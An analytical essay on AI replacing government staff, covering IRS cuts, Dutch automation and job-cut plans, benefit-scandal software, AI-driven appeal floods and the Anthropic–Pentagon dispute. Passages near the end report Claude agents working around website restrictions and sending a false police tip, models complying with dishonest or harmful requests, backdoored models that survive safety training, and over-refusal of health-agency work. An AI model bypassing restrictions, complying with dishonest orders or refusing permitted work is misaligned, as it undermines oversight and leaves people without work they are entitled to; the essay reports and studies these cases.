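Revenue per employee fell slightly in 2025, when it should have risen sharply if AI had made up for the lost staff. The measure is crude, because the staff figures include collectors who don't audit anyone and audits can take years. New audits of individuals also fell by 30 percent. The division for small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening audits from March to September 2025 because it didn't know what resources it would have, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). Third parties are least likely to report the income of these taxpayers. Americans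 fail to pay an estimated $696 billion in taxes a year, mostly by under-reporting income (NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026)).

Automated work held up much better. Revenue from collection rose by 17 percent between 2023 and 2025, mainly because the IRS resumed automated notices, an old technology that it had paused during the pandemic. In 2025 it sent about 3.2 million notices to people who hadn't filed a return, compared with none in 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. The IRS also processed almost 99 percent of the individual returns it received in the 2026 filing season with fewer employees (Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season*).

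The Treasury says enforcement revenue rose 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal 2026. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* explains that most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid balances, so the total can grow while audits decline. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration expects the effects of the IRS job cuts to become clearer over time.

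The agency also had to hire over 2,000 employees after the cuts to replace some of the people it lost (Cohn, 2026, *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*). By November 2026, TIGTA considered the headcount consistent with historical levels but noted that many experienced employees had left (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*). Experience matters most in complex audits, where AI is also weakest.

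The IRS never really tried to replace its examiners with the best models of 2026, so its results can't show whether that would work. Taxpayer 360, a tool meant to use AI to help staff resolve taxpayers' problems, ran late, and FedScoop reports that pilot users found bugs. Many of the people who could have installed and maintained an AI replacement were among the first to leave the IRS. According to FedScoop, the agency had lost 42 percent of its IT staff, compared with 30 percent of its whole workforce.

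## Benefits, permits and ministry casework

Benefit offices and permit departments work much like a tax agency. Somebody applies, an official compares the facts with a rule, and the office sends a letter. Conventional software took over much of this work decades ago. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the change in two Dutch agencies and is still a useful guide to which staff disappear and which remain.

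### From officials who decide to systems that decide

Street-level bureaucrats, officials who meet the public and have real freedom in their decisions, once awarded Dutch student grants. They judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They sometimes estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and they could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education.

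When computers arrived in the mid-1960s, they only stored files and printed letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s they mostly accepted or rejected the computer's proposals, an arrangement Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer made the decision. A person considered the application only if the student objected.

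Once students could enter their own data, the agency no longer needed the typists either. Bovens and Zouridis call this last stage a system-level bureaucracy, in which the computer handles routine cases from beginning to end. The hundreds of people who used to decide cases are gone, and the remaining staff design and maintain the system, manage its output, or deal with the public at help desks and in the objections department.

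This works best when a law has an if/then structure, one central agency applies it, and there are many thousands of similar cases. It works badly when a law only lists interests for an official to weigh. Lawmakers can change a law to suit the machine, as the Dutch did with traffic fines in 1990. Before then, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing. The new law set a fixed amount whatever the circumstances.

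Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in this, since a program can't be influenced by, say, seeing an applicant arrive by car. They cite research showing that decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. But the freedom to interpret the law had moved to the people who wrote the software, and their misreading of a rule affects every case, not just those one official handles. The student grants system, for example, contained an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected.

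### The parts of a case

Casework has six parts, shown here for a café owner who wants to put tables on the pavement.

| Part | The café's application | What software can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A form, a sketch and a photograph arrive | Read them and ask for anything missing | Reaching people who can't use the website |
| Checking | Is she the tenant, and how wide is the pavement? | Compare her answers with registers and maps | Facts that no register contains |
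| Applying rules | Tables must leave 1.5 metres free | Apply the rule exactly, once somebody has programmed it | Little, if the rule is clear |
| Discretion | A neighbour who uses a wheelchair objects | Summarise the arguments and suggest an outcome | Weighing interests that the law does not rank |
| Explanation | A letter gives reasons for the refusal | Write a clear letter | Making sure these were the real reasons |
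| Appeal | She says the map is out of date | Sort the objection and find the evidence | Giving somebody independent the power to overrule the first decision |

Conventional software already applies rules better than a language model does. The tests with tax returns showed that the model is more useful for writing that software, although it then decides what vague words in the rules mean, as a programmer otherwise would.

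Language models improve most on older systems in handling intake, exercising discretion and explaining decisions. Those systems required people to describe their lives in boxes on a form and left out whatever did not fit. Officials can use a model to analyze a letter about an unusual situation and identify why the standard rule may not suit it. That would restore some of the individual attention that Dutch students lost in 1986, but some of the old unfairness could also return because AI agents are still inconsistent.

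A language model can write fluent, lawful-sounding reasons for a decision that another program made on different grounds. The applicant would then appeal against those reasons instead of the actual ones.

### What AI has achieved in government offices

The best-known test of AI on office work is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. Experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs, and other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 48 percent of comparisons. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 83 percent, and today's models are considerably more capable.

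These percentages cover 44 occupations, five of them in government: compliance officers, administrative services managers, supervisors of police and detectives, recreation workers, and social workers for children, families and schools. The public part of the test has only five tasks for each occupation, or 25 in all for government, so a score for government alone would be imprecise. None of the five jobs consists mainly of deciding who qualifies for a benefit.

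A GDPval score also measures which of two documents an expert preferred, not how accurate they were. The AI received everything it needed at the start, whereas a caseworker's file is usually missing something, and she has to notice. The results are strong evidence that AI can draft an official's memo or plan, but much weaker evidence that it can close a caseworker's cases.

AI has had smaller effects in trials among civil servants. The French government tested an AI assistant for ten months before deciding in June 2026 to offer it to all public sector workers. The assistant cut the time spent writing by about 12 percent and the time spent summarising documents by 16 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026).

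British trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant produced conflicting results. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial at about the same time and also observed people doing set tasks. Copilot users wrote and summarised faster but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than people without it. The department found no good evidence that the tool had made its staff more productive.

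The two results can both be true, because staff can save time on emails without the department producing more. People are also poor judges of how much time they save, as the New Hampshire trial of police report-writing software showed. Both British trials used models that are now two years old, so the finding about spreadsheets in particular may no longer hold.

Forecasts have been much more optimistic. In March 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, estimated that central government handles about a billion transactions with citizens a year. It classed 143 million of them as complex but repetitive, and thought that AI could largely automate 84 percent of those. Saving one minute on each complex transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work, which is about a quarter of 1 percent of the British civil service's workforce of more than 500,000.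 To free 5 percent of the workforce, AI would have to save about 20 minutes per complex transaction.

The Tony Blair Institute forecast in July 2024 that AI could save a fifth of public sector workers' time. Critics objected that the institute had used AI to make the estimate. Both forecasts describe what might be possible, and neither measured an office that had achieved it.

### Why saved time has not removed posts

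The number of posts an assistant could free is at most:

posts freed = staff × share of time spent on the task × share of that time saved

Suppose that 1,000 officials spend 25 percent of their time writing and 10 percent summarising. If the French results held, the assistant would save writing time equal to 30 posts and summarising time equal to 16. That saving would be spread across all 1,000 people, at about an hour and a half a week each. To cut a post, a manager would have to combine those hours by moving work between people, and the official who leaves may be the only one who knows how to do some other task.

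The Dutch grants agency could do without its case officers because a computer took over their decisions completely. When staff only write faster, they tend to use the saved time to clear backlogs, write better letters or leave on time, which may be worth paying for but doesn't reduce the payroll.

Some governments do not want AI to replace officials. France has said that it will not accept an AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises the state's dealings with citizens. Elsewhere, some public bodies still lack the digital records that an AI would need. In February 2025, almost one in ten English health trusts had no electronic patient records.

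Computers also create work. Eric van der Burg, the Dutch state secretary responsible for making government more effective, told parliament in October 2026 that earlier digital projects had often led to more staff, extra tasks and higher spending on outside IT workers (Monterie (2026), in *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel*). The Netherlands, which automated student grants in the 1980s, had a record 160,000 central government officials at the end of 2025, 41 percent more than in 2018.

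### The Dutch plan to cut 25,000 posts

Van der Burg gave that warning while announcing that the Netherlands would try again. The cabinet wants to cut about 25,000 of the 160,000 posts, or 15 to 16 percent. It expects to save €900 million in 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Police and defence are exempt. Ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy will lose the most. Some departments could shrink by 45 or even 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026).

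This is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to cut a state's payroll with AI. The cabinet wants chatbots to answer the public around the clock and AI to take over administrative work on a large scale. Parliament has passed non-binding motions calling for AI to raise government productivity by 20 percent.

However, the government chose the number of posts to cut before working out what AI would do. It will set out its goals and savings plans for AI in the first quarter of 2027, and details of the cuts will follow in the spring budget update (Stan (2026), in *Dutch government jobs*). The 25,000 is therefore a budget target, not an estimate of how many officials AI can replace.

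Much of the saving is also supposed to come from elsewhere. The government plans to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year, cut its 28 advisory councils and 150 advisory committees, commission far fewer policy evaluations, standardise IT, sell buildings and have two employees share each desk. Dividing €3.5 billion by 25,000 gives €140,000 per post, which is more than most officials earn, so the figure probably includes much overhead.

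Scrapping a rule can save more labour than automating it. If a benefit no longer depends on who else lives in the house, there is no check for an official to carry out or a machine to get wrong. Van der Burg accepts that efficiency will not cover all the cuts, so the government will have to do less of some things and stop doing others (Darroch, 2026, *Van der Burg plans to use more AI*). The tax office and the employee benefits agency, which are already under strain, will probably not be spared.

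Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, doubts that the government will meet its targets, because new hiring followed earlier cuts. The recent record supports her. A previous savings target was due to reach €1 billion a year in 2029, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (2025). Yet members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, pointed out that central government grew by 3,934 full-time posts in the first half of 2025. At that rate, it would add 25,000 posts in just over three years. Even if the new plan fully succeeds, the government will still employ about 19 percent more people than in 2018.

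In a parliamentary debate in early December 2026, most parties wanted a more effective government but disagreed about what that meant. Mohammed Mohandis, of the opposition party PRO, asked what the government would stop doing with fewer officials. He and others support using AI to lighten officials' workload as long as people can still reach a human being, according to Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026). That condition limits the savings, because a system-level bureaucracy has only its help desks and objections departments left to cut.

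The savings may also be due too early. Van der Burg says the government has to invest before it can save (Van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*), but the first €900 million of savings is due in 2027, the year the AI plan appears. If agencies cut staff before the software works, they may lose the people who could have made it work, as the IRS did.

The government also wants Dutch and European suppliers where possible, although Europe builds few of the most capable models. That may not matter when a department wants a model to sort letters, but it might when the department wants help rewriting a 30-year-old payment system.

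A fall in headcount would not by itself show that AI had replaced anyone. Researchers would have to compare how many cases each agency closed per staff hour before and after the fall. They would also have to check whether errors and appeals had risen, whether consultants had taken over some of the work, and whether the agency had stopped doing some of it. They should count the hours citizens spend dealing with the agency too, since an agency can look efficient by shifting work to the public.

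### How simple programs harmed people on a large scale

Three governments cut the work of checking benefits in this way, with software far simpler than a language model.

| Scheme | Rule | People affected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Divide a year's income by 26 and assume that the person earned this amount every fortnight | About 433,000 | Complaints, tribunal rulings and a Federal Court case |
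| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Treat a mismatch in the records, or an unanswered questionnaire, as fraud | Up to about 40,000 | Claimants' lawyers, a federal lawsuit and a state audit |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, until 2019 | Reclaim a whole year's benefit because of a small error or shortfall | More than 40,000 parents | Parents and their lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |

**Robodebt.** Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, but the tax office records it by the year. Robodebt compared the two with a single division:

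assumed fortnightly income = yearly income / 26

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The program spreads her $26,000 evenly over the year, so it counts $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly reported no income. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the program calculates a debt of $500 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in total, although she owes nothing.

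Averaging gives the right answer only for people with a steady income, and many people claim benefits because their income has changed. Officials used to investigate each mismatch, sometimes by asking the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the program wrong with payslips that could be several years old. The government went from about 20,000 such checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week, mainly because it had shifted the hardest part of each check to the people it accused.

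Complaints were widespread by early 2017, and tribunal members began to rule that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the rulings settled only individual cases and the scheme continued. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was invalid. Under the scheme, it had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from recipients and collected about A$750 million. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method might be unlawful. People in the department already knew about the problem, so more capable software would not have helped.

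Michigan's unemployment agency laid off about a third of its staff around the time it introduced a program called MiDAS. The program looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and it too spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people had not worked. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer in time, the program could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds.

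The agency reviewed 22,427 cases in which the program alone had found fraud, and it found no fraud in 93 percent of them. When an official had also taken part, about 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. Human review helped a great deal, but officials who approve what a computer proposes can't be relied on to catch its mistakes.

**The Netherlands.** Officials were involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits cases, and software mainly helped choose which files they examined. From 2013 the tax office used a risk model that included Dutch citizenship as a factor. The greatest damage came from the rule officials then applied, which made parents repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, if they could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves. The tax office also labelled many of these parents fraudsters, which barred them from repaying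 in affordable instalments.

For years, the courts did not stop this. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until it reversed its position in October 2019. By then parents, their lawyer, two newsrooms and a few persistent members of parliament had uncovered much of what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the courts as well as the government, which resigned in January 2021.

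Putting right the failures of a system that was supposed to make checking benefits efficient has taken a great deal of labour. In May, Van der Burg (2026) told parliament that redress operations were among the extra tasks that had increased the number of government jobs.

All three governments coerced large numbers of people using arithmetic division, a comparison of records or a risk score. They already had the records and the legal power to take money. Errors also did the governments themselves little harm at first, so a high error rate seemed tolerable. A ruler who wants to frighten or impoverish benefit claimants therefore doesn't need better AI.

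These systems were stopped because people had somewhere to complain, lawyers were willing to take their cases, and governments gave way once they had lost. Even so, stopping them took about two years in Michigan, four in Australia and longer in the Netherlands. A state without independent courts could have run the same software indefinitely.

### When citizens use AI too

Objecting to a government decision used to take time and some knowledge of the law, so most people did not bother. A chatbot can now write the objection letter in a minute. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term agentic flooding for a surge in the number or complexity of requests, made possible by AI, that strains a public service. It reports 84 likely cases in 11 countries.

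In Germany, some social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. In Brazil, some people have applied for disability benefits with medical certificates forged with AI. Dutch municipalities have had a surge of objections to property valuations, so AI is already adding work for a state that plans to use it to save labour.

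Schmitz and colleagues started with 2,288 public services in 12 countries. They kept a case only if an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the surge to AI. Officials had done so in 58 of the 84 cases kept. These attributions make the cases credible, but they don't prove that AI caused the surges or show how common such cases are. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. The method also misses cases that nobody noticed, such as forms that an AI filled in with short, ordinary answers.

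Almost all the cases so far involve people who ask a chatbot for text and then submit it themselves. The requests became more complex in 90 percent of these cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Agents that find a benefit, fill in the form and follow up on their own could add many more requests. The services most at risk are those where a successful claim is worth money and a difficult procedure has kept people away, such as courts and tax refunds. Some benefit budgets are based on the assumption that many eligible people will never apply.

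The extra work from appeals can easily exceed the work an assistant saves. Suppose an office refuses 20,000 claimants a year, 5 percent of them appeal, and each appeal takes six hours. If an official works 1,500 hours a year, the office needs four officials to handle the appeals. If chatbots raised the share who appeal to 30 percent, it would need 24.

Governments can respond with AI of their own, and in a quarter of the 84 cases they have introduced tools for jobs such as sorting comments or detecting forged certificates. Schmitz and colleagues think that wider use could let an office handle far more cases, although the law in many countries restricts fully automated decisions. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), made up of officials from several governments, warns in *Governing with agentic AI* that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements to keep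 it safe. If both sides use AI, casework begins to depend on how capable the office's AI is compared with the applicants'. An office whose software reads letters adequately today may fall behind once applicants' agents learn which phrases get a claim approved.

The quicker response is to make applying harder again, with fees, limits or compulsory appointments. Schmitz and colleagues expect this to work, as it did in earlier surges, and consider the strain on governments moderate so far. But fees deter poor people most, whether or not their claims are valid. Many people accused under Robodebt paid debts they did not owe because contesting them was too hard. A chatbot could have helped them object, but a fee for objecting would have made it easier for the government to keep their money.

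## Whether AI officials would obey, and who would control them

Before Robodebt began, Australian government lawyers warned that it might be unlawful, but it still ran for four years. So employing people doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop an unlawful scheme. But people can leak, strike or refuse, and a ruler who plans something illegal has to allow for that. He may prefer a machine that makes more mistakes than an official but does none of these things.

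Secrecy alone could make the extra mistakes worthwhile. Suppose a programme to spy on the opposition needs n people, and each has a probability q of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. Then:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person involved in a secret programme has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, a programme with 1,000 officials has a 63 percent chance of exposure within a year. With 20 people and an AI system, the chance is 2 percent. In 2013 a single contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In a post on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak suspects that the public might never have heard of it without Snowden.

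Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that AI agents write out their reasoning and automatically create records, which other AI systems could search for suspicious behaviour. A ruler who controlled these records could keep them secret, but a court that obtained them might learn more than it would from questioning officials.

### How much refusals have mattered

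On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, although the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. Some militiamen had refused to turn up. Local party leaders asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and let the march pass.

A month later the Berlin Wall opened. Thousands of people had gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing after a party spokesman mistakenly announced that East Germans could travel at once. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control, kept phoning his superiors, got no useful orders, and finally opened the barrier himself. Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, credits border guards who refused to shoot, but Jäger was not defying an order to fire. A machine with instructions to check exit permits would have kept the barrier closed, unless its designers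 had foreseen such a situation.

Several commanders also refused orders in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Forethought thinks their refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Lawmakers reached the chamber and voted down the decree within hours.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides or refused to act.

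It is hard to tell how much the defections caused the success, because soldiers also desert governments that are about to fall anyway. Suppose 50 campaigns face weak governments, which fall 80 percent of the time, and 50 face strong ones, which fall 20 percent of the time. Soldiers defect in 40 of the first group and ten of the second, but the defections have no effect on the outcome. Campaigns with defections would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and those without would succeed 32 percent of the time. The order of events in single cases is better evidence. In Leipzig and Seoul, the security forces held back while their governments were still in office and could have given further orders.

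Rulers were also getting better at surviving protest before they had capable AI. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Human security forces do not always refuse to shoot, and in January 2026 Iran's fired on crowds. Automation would therefore remove a restraint that already fails sometimes, and it would make the most difference in countries where soldiers and officials are still willing to refuse orders.

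### Whether AI does as it is told

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 study in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues asked human and AI agents to cheat on someone else's behalf, for example by under-reporting income in a tax game. Many of the people refused when the instruction was openly dishonest, but the models usually complied. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating was the most effective way to restrain the models, but this offers little protection if the person who wants to cheat also writes the instructions. The study used models such as GPT-4o, which are now old, and tested petty dishonesty rather than repression.

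The 585 requests in *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey and colleagues, 2025) are closer to the work of a repressive state, covering subjects such as surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to as many as 97 or 98 percent of the requests in some categories, including propaganda and political manipulation. Larger commercial models may refuse more often, but a government could choose a model that refuses less.

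The requests in both studies also reveal their purpose, which makes them easier to refuse than orders in a real office would be. A real order might be just to summarise a file or check an address. An agent that would refuse to persecute anyone could still do one harmless-looking part of the work, as with politically chosen tax audits.

Models sometimes refuse legitimate work too. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records that Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. That was sensible for a health agency, but it also shows that a supplier can change what its model refuses to do, which it could not do to an officer's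 conscience.

An AI workforce can also depart from its instructions in ways nobody wants. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Fortune* reports that in one case a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

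The agents broke a rule and carried on with the task, which is almost the opposite of a conscientious refusal. Such behaviour would not protect the public from a ruler, and it could harm the ruler too. An agent that bypasses a technical barrier to finish a report might also bypass the barrier that keeps one ministry out of another's files.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to prevent the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, from using its AI model Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms already prohibited those two uses, but allowed the agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses"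 instead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, objected to giving a supplier a veto over the military. Patel supports Anthropic but accepts that an army cannot let a private company cut off technology it depends on. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

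On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March, under two laws. The next day, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

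OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. According to Barak, who works at OpenAI, they have an explicit understanding that the department will not use the company's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing data it has bought. The contract also prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons, and for now OpenAI does not work with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the agreement's technical safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. Even Barak says it is too soon to declare victory, because the result depends on how well the safeguards work in practice.

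Two courts have since ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, set aside one, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

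Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the appeals court read the second law as covering any supplier that manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deception or sabotage. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

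On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

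The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). It had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems, and it expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). Anthropic's refusal therefore created some months of extra work for the government but did not leave it without AI. It is impossible to say whether the refusal prevented any surveillance, since the government maintains that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal.

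Officials still wanted Anthropic's best model for some purposes. In April, while the dispute was in court, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence, according to news reports that Lin cites. A supplier has more bargaining power when its model is clearly better than the alternatives.

### What a supplier can still control

How much a supplier can do after a sale depends mainly on whose computers run the model. Companies that sell access usually host the model on servers they control. The Pentagon ran a version of Claude called Claude Gov on separate, secure systems. A government needs no contract with the developer to run an open-weight model.

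| Can the supplier… | Model on the supplier's servers | Model on the government's systems | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| see the requests? | Yes, unless the contract prevents it | No | No |
| stop a forbidden use? | Yes, if it notices | Only through training before delivery | Only through training before release, which users can undo |
| switch the model off? | Yes | No | No |
| withhold a better version? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it cannot recall the old one |

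Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, so the company would have learned of a breach only through a leak or an admission.

The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. It dropped that claim within a week and argued instead that the company could deliver an update it had secretly sabotaged. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the appeals court asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old one indefinitely.

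Lin and the appeals court can both be right. A supplier has no control over a copy it has delivered, but it gains influence as that copy falls behind newer models. This influence matters most for tasks such as cyber defence, where a model has to keep up with those of adversaries. If an old model sorts benefit forms well enough, the government can keep it for years and ignore the supplier.

A ruler also has to worry about hidden behaviour in a model he did not train. At a hearing in May, an appeals judge called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), and the government conceded in Lin's court that this is equally true of other companies' models. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models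 to misbehave when given a particular trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A ruler who chose an open-weight model would not need the supplier's permission to use it, but he still would not know whether it would reliably obey him.

Suppliers that can place safeguards inside a government's system may have a better chance of preventing abuse. OpenAI's agreement lets it do this and send its own engineers. Barak argues that such safeguards need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, precisely because it is on a mass scale. If a filter had only a 1 percent chance of recognising each forbidden request, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 requests would all get past it is:

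0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004 percent

But real requests are not independent, because someone who finds a harmless-looking wording can use it a million times. The filter also has to alert a person who can act. Forethought considers companies badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid the companies to keep any data.

### Whether government AI should refuse illegal orders

If suppliers cannot supervise their customers, the limits could be built into the model itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to act illegally even when the person in charge orders it, as soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders. The government could still choose its policies, but it could not use the agents to break the law.

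Forethought supports the idea and lists open questions about it, such as which laws an agent must follow and how it should decide that an action would probably break one. The second question is hard partly because illegal orders may be rare. If one order in 10,000 were illegal and the agent judged 99 percent of orders correctly, about 99 in every 100 refusals would be mistaken. An agent that referred doubtful orders to an independent lawyer instead of refusing them would do less damage, but in this example the lawyer would have to read about 100 orders to find an illegal one.

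Somebody also has to decide what the law means. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court, considering the same events, found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. An agent ordered to remove Claude in March 2026 would have had to guess which court was right. An agent that deferred to the government's own lawyers would have helped the NSA collect phone records. The NSA argued that every American's records were "relevant" to investigations because some might prove useful later, and a secret court approved the programme for years.

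In many countries, the law requires repression. An agent that followed the law in Iran would enforce the dress code. Forethought suggests a narrower requirement, that government AI should at least not help anyone overthrow the constitutional order. This would cover soldiers sent to stop a parliament from voting, but not a tax agency that audits the opposition a little more often each year.

Patel fears that a government could instead classify any model that refuses its orders as a safety risk and ban it. He would rather let companies train models with different values and let users choose between them. That would protect citizens when they use AI themselves, but not when their government chooses the most obedient model. Legislators would therefore have to set the requirements for government systems before officials buy them. In the United States, Forethought sees an opportunity to do this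 in the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year.

### The people who remain

Even a heavily automated state would still depend on some people besides those who make arrests.

| People | What they still do | How they could obstruct a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Set aims and give orders | Refuse to pass on an order, or reveal it |
| Engineers | Train, test and repair the systems | Delay an update, or build in a limit |
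| Operators | Assign tasks and read the results | Notice who the targets are and tell somebody |
| Data suppliers | Provide phone, bank and camera records | Cut off the records or challenge the demand in court |

Automation changes what these people have to do to stop something. A telephone company clerk who receives a separate request for each customer's records can refuse any one of them. Once the company has connected its database to the government's, the government keeps receiving records unless somebody deliberately cuts the connection, which is a much more visible act of defiance than leaving a request unanswered.

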